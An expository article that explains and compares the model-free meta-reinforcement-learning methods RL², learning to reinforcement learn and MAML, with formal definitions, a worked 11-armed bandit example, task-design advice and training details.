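# Model-free meta-reinforcement learning: RL², learning to reinforcement learn, and MAML compared

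## What meta-reinforcement learning is and where the three methods came from

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new task from little experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. This trial and error is slow, and the agent usually starts it afresh for every task. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes meta-RL as using sample-inefficient machine learning to produce sample-efficient RL algorithms, or parts of them, where a sample is one interaction with the environment.

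The field's two standard designs come from three papers. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (*RL²*, 2016) and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, 2016) independently trained neural networks that adapt to a new task by updating their memory while their weights stay fixed. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, 2017) developed MAML, which adapts through small changes to the weights, as in ordinary learning, but trains the weights from which those changes start.

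Beck and colleagues illustrate the aim with an agent that stands at the centre of a circle. In each task, the goal is at a different point on the circle, and the agent does not know where. A standard RL algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn to reach one goal from scratch. An agent that has practised on many goals around the circle can find a new one within a handful of attempts.

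### Learning a single task

Formally, a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, P_0, R, \gamma, T \rangle$. On the circle, the states $\mathcal{S}$ are the agent's possible positions and the actions $\mathcal{A}$ are short steps in any direction. $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the probability that a step from one position leads to another, and $P_0$ is the distribution of starting positions; here the agent always starts at the centre. The reward $R(s,a)$ is, say, 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run from a starting state until the agent finishes or reaches the time limit $T$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Two tasks with different goals are MDPs that differ only in $R$.

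A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

In a worked example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours the shorter route. The value function $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ is an agent's expected return from state $s$ when it follows the policy $\pi$. The goal of RL is to find the policy with the highest expected return from the start of an episode, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G_0]$.

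In the work on RL² and MAML the policy is a neural network with weights $\theta$, and training means changing $\theta$ so that $J$ rises. A policy gradient method estimates the direction of steepest increase from the agent's own episodes. The probability of a whole episode is a product: the probability of the starting state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the terms $\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ in that sum contain $\theta$. The unknown dynamics $P$ therefore vanish from the gradient. What remains is the formula behind REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

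$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right]$$

(With $\gamma$ below 1, the exact gradient has an extra factor $\gamma^t$ in each term, which most implementations leave out.) The algorithm runs the current policy for some episodes, then makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. If the agent on the circle wanders north-east into the goal, the update makes north-eastward steps more probable. An episode that misses the goal has a return of zero and changes nothing, so early learning depends on reaching the goal by chance. The estimate is also noisy, because the update reinforces pointless detours on the way to the goal along with the useful steps.

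Practical methods reduce the noise by comparing $G_t$ with an estimate of $V(s_t)$, so that an action becomes more likely when its return exceeds the estimate. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the result as usually more stable and efficient than a pure policy gradient. Duan and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which also limits how much a single update can change the policy's action probabilities. Wang and colleagues used advantage actor-critic, which trains a value estimate (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor) and weights each action by its advantage, which is its return minus the critic's estimate.

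All of these methods are model-free. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a 2018 guide to the kinds of RL algorithm, defines a model as a function that predicts state transitions and rewards. A model-based method learns such a function, or starts with one, and uses it to plan or to train. A model-free method learns a policy or values directly. On the circle, a model-based agent would learn where each step leads and which places give reward, then work out a route. A model-free agent would become more likely to repeat steps that had led to reward. Planning can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs, but *Part 2* explains that an agent may exploit errors in a learned model and then perform badly in the real environment. Model-free methods forgo the benefit of planning, but they tend to be easier to implement and tune.

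### Memory and the two loops

If ordinary RL trains one policy on all the goals at once, with the agent's position as the only input, the policy can learn a search route, such as going out to the rim and then clockwise along it. But it cannot learn to go straight to a goal that the agent found in the previous episode, because its input at the centre is the same whether or not the agent has already found the goal.

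A recurrent neural network removes this limit. Besides its current input $x_t$ it takes in a list of numbers that it computed at the previous step, its hidden state:

$$h_t = f_\theta(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The weights $\theta$ are the same at every step, while $h_t$ changes with each new input and can retain some information from every input since the last reset. If the inputs include rewards and the hidden state isn't reset between episodes, $h_t$ can store the position of the goal. The agent then starts the second episode back at the centre but with a different hidden state, so it can act differently. Training has to find weights that make the network store the right information, because the equation alone doesn't ensure this.

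That training involves learning at two speeds. Beck and colleagues treat an RL algorithm as a function $f$ that maps the data $\mathcal{D}$ from a task to the parameters $\phi$ of a policy. People normally design $f$ by hand. Meta-RL instead gives $f$ its own parameters $\theta$, so that $\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$, and learns them. The inner loop, or adaptation, is the fast learning within one task that produces $\phi$. The outer loop is the slow learning across tasks that changes $\theta$. It draws a task from a distribution of tasks, runs the inner loop, measures the rewards that the resulting policies collect, and adjusts $\theta$ to improve the inner loop. This phase is called meta-training. In meta-testing, researchers fix $\theta$ and measure how well the inner loop adapts to new tasks.

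In a recurrent meta-learner such as RL², $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\phi$ is its hidden state, which may change at every step. In a gradient-based meta-learner such as MAML, $\theta$ is a set of starting weights, and $\phi$ is what those weights become after one or a few policy-gradient steps on the new task. Both kinds of meta-learner need to train on a variety of tasks. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) points out that an agent trained in a single maze just learns the solution to that maze.

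### Meta-learning before 2016

The word "meta-learning" had other uses in RL before these three methods. Wang and colleagues trace the term "meta-RL" to *Simple principles of metalearning* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1996). The same three authors' 1997 paper, *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describes a system of this kind. Its learner runs continuously without restarting, and some of its actions modify its own policy. It saves the old settings before each modification. From time to time it checks whether it has earned reward faster since the latest surviving change than since the one before, and if not, it restores the saved settings. The system has no fixed boundary between learning and learning to learn, and learning to learn never stops.

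A narrower sense of "meta-learning" came from work on the brain. Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, used the term for automatically tuning three numbers that researchers often set by hand: the learning rate, the discount factor, and a "temperature" that controls how often the agent explores. Their method left the hand-designed learning rule itself unchanged.

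The recurrent approach descends directly from work on supervised learning, without rewards. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell trained recurrent networks by gradient descent on families of functions. At each step the network received an input $x$ and the correct output for the previous input, and had to predict the output $y$ for $x$. The function changed from one sequence to the next, so the network could predict well only by inferring the current function from the earlier pairs. After training, the network could still improve its predictions on each new function with its weights frozen, because the learning now took place in its hidden state.

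In a companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) argued that any recurrent network with random weights is already a learning algorithm, though a very poor one, and that ordinary gradient descent on the weights can improve it. Of the several architectures they tried, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), in which gates control what enters and leaves the memory cells, succeeded fully. One trained LSTM needed about ten examples to learn any of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, and another needed about thirty to learn a quadratic function of two variables.

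Younger and colleagues also examined the networks' internal states. The Boolean network represented the sixteen functions with a four-cell binary code, and a network for a family with three adjustable parameters stored three continuous values in its memory. These problems were small and well-defined, but the results show one form a learned algorithm can take. The networks learned quickly because they only had to identify a member of a family they had already been trained on.

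### The papers of 2016 and 2017

Adapting this scheme to RL meant replacing the previous correct answer with the previous action and its reward. This makes the problem harder because a reward gives information only about the action the agent chose. The agent therefore has to decide what to try as well as how to use what it learns, which Duan and colleagues saw as the main difference from the supervised work.

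Duan and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI, wanted to reduce the amount of experience deep RL needs to learn a task. The best systems of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes to master one Atari game, equivalent to nearly 40 days of continuous play, where a human player had needed two hours. They attributed the gap mainly to the lack of a good prior, meaning useful expectations about a task before it begins. Bayesian RL offers a principled way to supply and update a prior, but the exact calculation is intractable in all but the simplest cases. They proposed using the distribution of training tasks as the prior and having a slow, general-purpose RL algorithm distil it into the weights of a recurrent network. The name RL² refers to this use of RL to learn an RL algorithm.

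Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind in London, were also motivated by the large amount of data that deep RL needs. They added that deep RL systems specialise in one narrow domain, while people adapt flexibly when conditions change. Their paper also appeared in November 2016 and discusses RL² as parallel work. They wrote that the two projects differed in their choice of tasks. Duan and colleagues concentrated on fairly unstructured families of tasks, such as MDPs with random transitions and rewards, and compared their agent with algorithms designed by experts. Wang and colleagues wanted families with a regular structure, because an agent can acquire a biased, and therefore efficient, way of learning from them. The methods are so similar that Beck and colleagues call both RL².

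Finn and colleagues designed MAML as a single method for learning from few examples in image classification, regression and RL, using any network trained by gradient descent. Earlier meta-learners had either learned an update rule, which added parameters, or required a particular architecture, such as a recurrent network. MAML adds no parameters and uses ordinary gradient descent as its update rule. It learns starting weights from which one or a few gradient steps, on a small amount of data, give good performance on a new task. Because these are ordinary gradient steps, a user can also take more of them than were used in training. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley was an author of both RL² and MAML. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, treat RL² as the first landmark of the memory-based family and MAML as the first of the gradient-based family.

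### What fast adaptation costs

Beck and colleagues identify two drawbacks to meta-training an agent to learn new tasks quickly. The first is that meta-training takes far more experience than learning one task, because it has to produce a whole learning algorithm, often across many tasks. If meta-training takes $M$ interactions, learning a task from scratch takes $s$, and adapting to it after meta-training takes $a$, then meta-RL uses less experience overall only after more than $M/(s-a)$ new tasks. With the invented figures $M$ = 100 million, $s$ = 200,000 and $a$ = 1,000, that is about 500 tasks.

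A raw count can be misleading, though, because some interactions are slower or riskier than others. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that must learn its way around each customer's kitchen. Random exploration is fast and safe in a simulated kitchen but slow and possibly dangerous in a real one, so a very large $M$ may be acceptable if it makes $a$ small.

The second drawback is a loss of generality. The outer loop fits the learning algorithm to the training tasks, so an agent that has learned to search the rim of the circle may never look inside it. An ordinary policy gradient method is slow, but it makes no assumptions about the circle. Some loss of generality is hard to avoid. Schmidhuber and colleagues argued in 1997 that the solutions to arbitrary problems almost never have information in common, so experience can carry over only between tasks of a "particularly friendly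 kind".

RL² and MAML differ in how general they are. RL²'s recurrent policy approximates the best possible behaviour for the training distribution, but Beck and colleagues warn that it may generalise poorly to tasks outside that distribution. MAML's inner loop is a policy gradient algorithm, which under certain conditions can eventually learn any task, even one unlike those in training. However, it must collect complete episodes before its first update.

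## Setting up the tasks, the episodes and the objective

Before meta-training, a researcher has to choose the tasks the agent will practise on, how long it will spend in each, and which of its rewards will count. The outer loop can only produce the kind of learning that these choices reward. The agent gains nothing by adapting if one fixed behaviour works in every task, or by remembering where the goal was if every task ends as soon as the goal is found.

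### Choosing the tasks

Beck and colleagues note that the MDPs in a task distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$ usually share their states and actions and differ only in their rewards $R$, their dynamics $P$ or their starting states $P_0$. Finn and colleagues changed only the rewards in their robot simulations. In one, a four-legged "ant" robot had to run at a target speed between 0 and 3, drawn at random for each task. Hoppmann and Scholz describe a racing game in which the dynamics change because some tracks are more slippery than others. Duan and colleagues varied both rewards and dynamics in small random MDPs with ten states and five actions.

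The way tasks differ determines what the agent has to find out. A racing agent can detect a slippery track from the way the car moves, before it has received any reward. An agent looking for an invisible goal can locate the goal only from the reward. If the tasks differ only in where the agent starts, it has nothing to find out, because it can see its own state and, with the same rewards and dynamics, one policy is best from every starting point.

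The researcher also has to keep some tasks out of training. Hoppmann and Scholz describe a three-way split into training tasks, validation tasks for checking progress during meta-training, and test tasks for the final measurement. A continuous range of target speeds provides unlimited new tasks, but other families of tasks are finite. Duan and colleagues trained on 1,000 randomly generated mazes and tested on another 1,000. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 images for a picture-choice task and held out another 1,000. Each task used two images, so the training set contained about 500,000 possible pairs. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used far fewer tasks, with 32 environments for training and 64 for testing.

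Testing an agent on new tasks from the training distribution shows whether it can learn more tasks of a familiar kind, while tasks from a different distribution, called out-of-distribution tasks, show whether its way of learning works more widely. Duan and colleagues trained an agent on 5×5 mazes, then tested it on new 5×5 mazes and on 9×9 mazes.

### Trials, episodes and memory

Duan and colleagues define a trial as a series of episodes in one fixed MDP. Each trial begins with a newly drawn task and the agent's memory cleared. In each later episode of the trial, the agent returns to a starting state but keeps its memory. The agent also receives a termination flag, which changes from 0 to 1 when an episode ends, so the agent can tell a return to the start from an ordinary move.

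Wang and colleagues use the same words differently. Their "episode" is everything that happens in one task between two memory resets, and their "trial" is a single round within it.

| Meaning | Duan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Beck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the experience in one task | trial | episode | trial or lifetime |
| One run or round within the task | episode | trial | episode |

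The difference is most confusing in bandit problems, where there are no states to move between and the agent repeatedly pulls one of several "arms", each with its own distribution of rewards. Duan and colleagues count each pull as a one-step episode, so 100 pulls on the same bandit make one trial of 100 episodes. Wang and colleagues call the same 100 pulls one episode of 100 trials.

The length of a trial depends on how much the agent has to learn. Duan and colleagues gave their agent two episodes in each maze, of up to 250 steps each. Two is the smallest number that makes remembering the target useful, since the agent can find it in the first episode and go straight back to it in the second. In the random MDPs, where the agent had many rewards and transition probabilities to estimate, trials ran from 10 to 100 episodes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies the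 same structure to agents built on large language models. Each trial is a sequence of attempts at one task, and the agent can learn from earlier attempts, whereas ordinary RL treats the attempts as independent.

In MAML, the adapted weights carry information from the early episodes to the later ones, so returning to the learned starting weights before each new task is equivalent to clearing a recurrent network's memory.

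### Which rewards count

Beck and colleagues write the objective for both kinds of meta-learner as one formula. Let a trial consist of $H$ episodes $\tau_0, \dots, \tau_{H-1}$, and let $G(\tau_n)$ be the discounted return of episode $\tau_n$. The outer loop looks for the parameters $\theta$ of the inner loop $f_\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{n=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_n) \,\Big|\, f_\theta, \mathcal{M}\right]\right]$$

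$H$ is the task horizon, though Finn and colleagues use the same letter for the number of steps in an episode. $K$, called the shot, is the number of episodes at the start of the trial that don't count toward the objective, so the agent can explore during them without being penalized for poor returns.

In RL², $K = 0$, so every reward in the trial counts. The discounting also runs on through the whole trial instead of starting afresh in each episode:

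$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{RL}^2}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{HT-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

Duan and colleagues note that maximising this total is equivalent to minimising regret, the reward an agent loses by not behaving optimally from the start. The discount factor matters more here than in a single episode. With their value of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead is weighted by 0.37, and one 500 steps ahead by less than 0.01. Their longest bandit trials had 500 pulls, so the last rewards had almost no effect on how much the agent should explore at the beginning.

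MAML normally counts only the returns after adaptation. In the simplest case, $K = 1$ and $H = 2$, so the agent uses one episode to compute the update and a second to measure the result. A single episode gives a very noisy gradient, so in practice both numbers are larger. Finn and colleagues used 20 episodes for the update ($K = 20$) when they trained an agent to reach goals on a plane. The inner loop computes the update from the rewards in those 20 episodes, but the objective doesn't include them.

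With $K = 0$, exploration must lead to enough extra reward later in the trial to make up for the reward it sacrifices. With $K > 0$, the agent can take risks in the free episodes, and the best use of them is always to gather information. If it still has too little information after those episodes, the amount of further exploration that is worthwhile depends on the number of remaining episodes, $H - K$. An objective with free episodes suits a robot that can practise safely before it starts work. If an agent's mistakes matter from the first step, $K = 0$ describes more accurately what its user wants.

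### The unknown task as a hidden state

An agent that enters a new task can see its state but not which task it is in. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that give only incomplete information about the true state. In the version that Beck and colleagues set out, the full state is the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s_t)$ and the observation is

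$$o_t = (s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

The hidden part, $\mathcal{M}$, stays the same throughout the trial. When an episode ends, the agent moves to a new starting state in the same task. One episode of the POMDP is therefore a whole trial, which helps explain Wang and colleagues' vocabulary. Duan and colleagues trace this treatment of an unknown MDP to A. A. Feldbaum's 1960 dual control theory, in which a controller must steer a system while improving its estimate of it.

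In an ordinary MDP the current state is all an agent needs to choose the best action. In a POMDP the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen, or on a summary that leaves out nothing relevant. One such summary is the belief $b_t$, the probability of each possible task given the history so far. It starts as the task distribution, $b_0 = p(\mathcal{M})$, and Bayes' rule updates it after every step:

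$$b_{t+1}(\mathcal{M}) \propto b_t(\mathcal{M}) \; P_{\mathcal{M}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \; p_{\mathcal{M}}(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A task becomes more probable if the observed state and reward were more likely under it than under the other tasks. The agent looking for a goal on a circle starts with its belief spread evenly around the rim. When it searches a stretch without finding the goal, the probability of that stretch drops to zero and the probability of the rest rises.

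Adding the belief to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its states are pairs $(s_t, b_t)$, which researchers call hyperstates. Its reward is the average over the tasks that the agent still considers possible:

$$R^+(s_t, b_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim b_t}\left[R_{\mathcal{M}}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The probability of the next state is averaged in the same way, and the next belief follows from Bayes' rule. The policy with the highest expected return in this new MDP is the Bayes-optimal policy. Its objective is the meta-RL objective with $K = 0$, apart from differences in discounting. It gathers information only when doing so is likely to raise the return before the trial ends, so it must also account for the time left. Wang and colleagues gave their bandit agents the current step number as an input.

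In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) compare Bayes-optimal behaviour with posterior sampling, a common shortcut. Their agent has to find a goal in one region of a small grid over six episodes of 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal policy searches the possible squares one after another and, from the second episode, does as well as a policy that knows where the goal is. Posterior sampling picks a possible goal at random from its belief about where the goal is, takes the shortest route there and, if it finds nothing, picks another. It crosses the same squares repeatedly and needs all six episodes to match the Bayes-optimal policy's performance.

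Zintgraf and colleagues list three obstacles to calculating the Bayes-optimal policy exactly: the form of the true rewards and dynamics is usually unknown, the belief update is often intractable, and planning over every belief the agent might come to hold is typically intractable too. Meta-RL avoids these calculations. The history contains everything needed to compute the belief, so a recurrent network could in principle learn to carry an equivalent of the belief in its hidden state.

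### An 11-armed bandit worked by hand

One of the bandits that Wang and colleagues designed is small enough to solve on paper. It has eleven arms, and the agent gets five pulls. One of the first ten arms is the target and always gives a reward of 5, while the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm gives one tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that the target is arm 2. Rewards from the eleventh arm range from 0.1 to 1 and average 0.55. The target changes at random from task to task, but the eleventh arm always identifies it.

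At the start, each of the ten candidates has a probability of 1/10 under the belief. Pulling a candidate yields $(5 + 9 \times 1)/10 = 1.4$ on average, while pulling the informative arm yields 0.55, so an agent that considers only the next reward would never pull the informative arm.

Suppose the agent tries one candidate after another and stays with the target once it has found it. By pull $t$ it has found the target with probability $t/10$, so its expected reward on that pull is $5 \times t/10 + 1 \times (1 - t/10) = 1 + 0.4t$. If it pulls the informative arm first instead, it learns immediately which arm is the target and can collect 5 on each of the four remaining pulls.

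| Expected reward on pull | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try candidates in turn | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Ask the informative arm first | 0.55 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.55 |

Asking gives up 0.85 on the first pull but nearly doubles the total. Asking late is worse than asking first, because an agent that tries one candidate and asks only if that isn't the target has an expected total of about 17.4.

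In the same bandit, the best strategy depends on the objective. With a single pull, asking is a mistake, because the agent has no chance to use the answer. With two pulls, asking first is worth 5.55, against 3.2 for trying the candidates in turn. If only the fifth pull counts ($K = 4$, $H = 5$), the agent can ask on any of the first four and still earn 5. This objective rewards knowing the target in time but, unlike a total over all the pulls, gives no credit for finding it sooner. Discounting weakens the case for asking. At the discount factor of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues used, asking first is still worth 12.4 against 6.8, but below about 0.22, trying the candidates in turn would be worth more.

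The trained agent learned to pull the informative arm once on each new task and then the target arm on every remaining pull. Wang and colleagues also ran Thompson sampling, which is posterior sampling for bandits, and supplied it with the true prior. It searched the candidates and never used the informative arm, because it always pulls the arm that would be best if its current guess about the task were true, and the informative arm is never the best arm. UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms it has tried less often, did worse still, because it kept trying new arms even after it had found the target.

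The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn to give up reward for information, but it requires little memory. The network receives its previous action and reward as inputs, so a policy with no hidden state could follow the two rules involved. If the previous action was the informative arm, the reward identifies the target, and the agent pulls that arm next. If the previous reward was 5, the agent repeats its last action.

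### When training misses the best strategy

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises the RL² objective, but training may not find it. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe how an agent can learn not to explore. Their bandit has one safe arm that always gives a higher reward than the average arm but a lower reward than the best one. A newly initialised agent can't yet use what it discovers, so it doesn't reliably return to the best arm after finding it. Exploring therefore lowers its total reward, and the agent learns to stay with the safe arm. Once it stops exploring, it never gets the experience it needs to learn to use its discoveries. RL² scored 56.1 on this problem, while Thompson sampling scored 123.3.

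Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, scored 127.7. It trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, and combines them only after training. It rewards the exploring policy for the returns the exploiting policy then achieves. Norman and Clune changed two other test problems so that exploration no longer required a sacrifice, and the standard methods improved considerably. This supports their explanation of the failure.

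The agent of Wang and colleagues also had to give up immediate reward, yet it didn't get stuck, possibly because the clue was so valuable. Suppose a half-trained agent uses its first pull to get the clue, then on each remaining pull follows it with probability $p$ and otherwise picks a candidate at random. Its expected reward is $6.15 + 14.4p$, compared with 7.0 for picking random candidates on all five pulls. Getting the clue is therefore better once $p$ exceeds about 6%, so even a weak tendency to follow the clue gives training something to reinforce. Wang and colleagues also made the clue easier to read by giving each possible reward its own input to the network.

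Another remedy is to change $K$. Stadie and colleagues modified RL² so that the network still receives all its rewards as inputs, but the outer loop treats those from the first few episodes as zero. They tested this version, E-RL², on Krazy World, a grid whose tiles can give reward, kill the agent or make it slide, with effects that change between tasks. Plain RL² tended to find one goal and then stop exploring, and E-RL² achieved the best final score. The comparison somewhat favours E-RL², because Stadie and colleagues scored only the fourth and fifth episodes of each trial. E-RL² trained for that measure, whereas RL² trained for the total reward over all its episodes. Ignoring early rewards also leaves the outer loop with fewer rewards to learn from.

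An agent may also explore when its objective doesn't reward exploration. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports experiments with bandits and grid worlds in which the same task recurred for a varying number of episodes. More repetitions made early exploration more rewarding, as the theory predicts. But when the discount factor between episodes was zero, so that rewards from later episodes didn't count towards the objective, the agents still explored, with no appreciable loss of performance. Something other than the stated objective must have sustained the exploration, so exploration alone doesn't show that an agent is weighing the reward it loses now against the reward it may gain later.

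### Set-up errors and their signs

An agent that adapts should do better late in a trial than at the start, and Stadie and colleagues recommend measuring this gap directly. If the scores are flat, one possible cause is that a single fixed policy solves every task. Duan and colleagues note that their objective forces an agent to adapt only if different tasks require different strategies. A designer can accidentally remove this need, for example by making the goal visible so that the state reveals the task.

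Comparing the agent with two other policies can help find the cause. The first has no memory and trains on all the tasks. The second is an oracle, which receives the task's identity, such as the position of the goal, as an extra input. Finn and colleagues used an oracle as an upper bound. If the memoryless policy scores about as well as the oracle, knowing the task barely improves performance and the researcher needs different tasks. If the oracle scores far higher, the information is valuable but the agent is failing to obtain, keep or use it.

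Resetting the memory between episodes can stop an agent from exploring. The mistake is easy to make because ordinary recurrent RL resets the hidden state when an episode ends. Duan and colleagues tried resetting only part of the hidden state between episodes and found no improvement over keeping all of it. A memory that is too short can have a similar effect. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, agents stopped exploring once their memory fell below a critical length.

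Withholding the reward from the network's input is just as damaging when rewards vary between tasks. The outer loop still uses the rewards to adjust the weights, so the code can look correct, but the policy cannot identify the task. When Wang and colleagues removed this input, their agents performed at chance level, even on the easiest bandits. In the 11-armed bandit, an agent without reward input has an expected return of at most $5 \times 1.4 = 7.0$. The previous action must also be an input. The policy samples its actions, so without this input the network has no record of which arm produced the reward. If only the dynamics vary, the agent may still be able to identify the task without the reward, using its actions and the states that follow.

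Training on too few tasks has a different sign, which Hoppmann and Scholz call meta-overfitting. The agent adapts well to the training tasks but poorly to new ones. It can memorise a solution to each training task and learn only to recognise which one it is in. The remedy is to train on more tasks, and the only way to detect the problem is to test on held-out tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz caution that a difference in reward between training and test tasks is informative only if the two sets have similar reward functions, since a lower score may otherwise mean that the test tasks offer less reward.

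An agent can improve clearly within each trial without having meta-learned, because some tasks are so easy that any learner improves quickly. Stadie and colleagues make this criticism of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that Finn and colleagues used, writing that an agent can learn it in a few gradient steps from random weights. But Finn and colleagues found that randomly initialised policies did much worse than MAML when the half-cheetah had to match a target speed. Comparison with a control that starts from random weights and gets the same number of updates shows how much of the improvement is due to meta-training.

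## Training a recurrent policy: RL² and learning to reinforcement learn

The outer loop trains a recurrent meta-learner with an ordinary policy-gradient method, treating each trial as one long episode. Duan and colleagues tested this method on bandits, random MDPs and mazes. In the bandits and MDPs, it matched or beat algorithms designed by experts when trials were short, but did worse than the best of them when trials were long. Much of the later work on recurrent policies tries to explain or fix that weakness.

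### The training loop

Beck and colleagues write the method as a short loop, and Duan and colleagues supply the practical details:

1. Draw a task from the task distribution and clear the hidden state.
2. Form the first input. There is no previous action or reward yet, so placeholder values fill their places.
3. Compute the new hidden state from the old one and the input $(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, d_{t-1})$, where $d_{t-1}$ is the termination flag. A final layer turns the hidden state into a probability for each action.
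4. Sample an action, carry it out, and go back to step 3 with the new state, the action, its reward and the new flag.
5. When an episode ends, return to a starting state but keep the hidden state. When the last episode of the trial ends, go back to step 1 with a new task.
6. After enough trials to fill a batch, update the weights to raise the discounted return over whole trials. Then collect a new batch.

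Meta-testing uses the same loop without step 6. In the bandit experiments, a batch contained 250,000 steps, or 2,500 trials of 100 pulls.

The state shows the agent where it is, and the previous action and reward give it evidence about the task. Without the termination flag, each restart would look like a result of the agent's last action. In Duan and colleagues' random MDPs, a trial of 100 episodes would contain 99 of these false transitions.

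Some versions add a step counter to the network's input, since otherwise the network has to learn to count steps in its hidden state. Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL^3*, gave their version of RL² two counters, one for the whole trial and one for the current episode.

The reward can be a useful input even when every task has the same reward function. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) trained a simulated walking robot that could observe its position but not its velocity. Adding past rewards to the input raised its return from 981.6 to 1345.0, possibly because the rewards helped to reveal its speed.

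### How the first episode gets credit for the second

The update in step 6 uses the policy gradient for a single task, with the hidden state in place of the state and the whole trial in place of the episode:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, \hat{A}_t\right]$$

The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the rest of the trial went than expected. If an agent finds the goal in the first episode and reaches it faster in the second, the actions that found it get some of the credit for the faster run. Training also has to improve the memory. Since each $h_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$, backpropagation through time computes the gradient backwards through the trial. It adjusts both the weights that stored the goal's position in the first episode and those that used it in the second.

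Duan and colleagues estimated the advantage with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up a series of one-step surprises:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $V$ is the estimated return for the rest of the trial. It also comes from a recurrent network, because the same state is worth more to an agent that knows where the goal is. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights in the sum shrink for later steps. In the bandits and random MDPs it was 0.3, which reduces the weight of a surprise four steps later to under 1%. An informative pull therefore gets nearly all its credit from an immediate rise in $V$, which occurs only after $V$ has learned to predict higher returns when the agent has useful information. In the mazes $\lambda$ was 0.99, so rewards dozens of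 steps later counted directly, but the estimate was noisier.

### The two papers' choices

Wang and colleagues used the same basic loop but made different choices for most of its parts.

| | Duan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Memory network | GRU with 256 units | LSTM with 48 units; up to two stacked LSTMs, with 256 and 64 units, for choosing pictures |
| Outer loop | TRPO | Advantage actor-critic |
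| Policy and value estimate | Separate networks, except in mazes | One shared network |
| Time in one task | 10 to 500 bandit pulls, 10 to 100 MDP episodes or 2 maze episodes | One continuous run of 5 to 150 steps, or up to 3,600 for choosing pictures |
| Additional input | Termination flag | Step number, except for choosing pictures |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.8, or tuned for the task |

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM. At each step it computes a candidate for the new hidden state, and a gate for each number in the state sets how much of the old value to keep. When the gates keep nearly all of the old values, stored information can last many steps almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues didn't set out to compare architectures, but Ni and colleagues later compared LSTMs and GRUs across a range of problems and generally found no significant difference.

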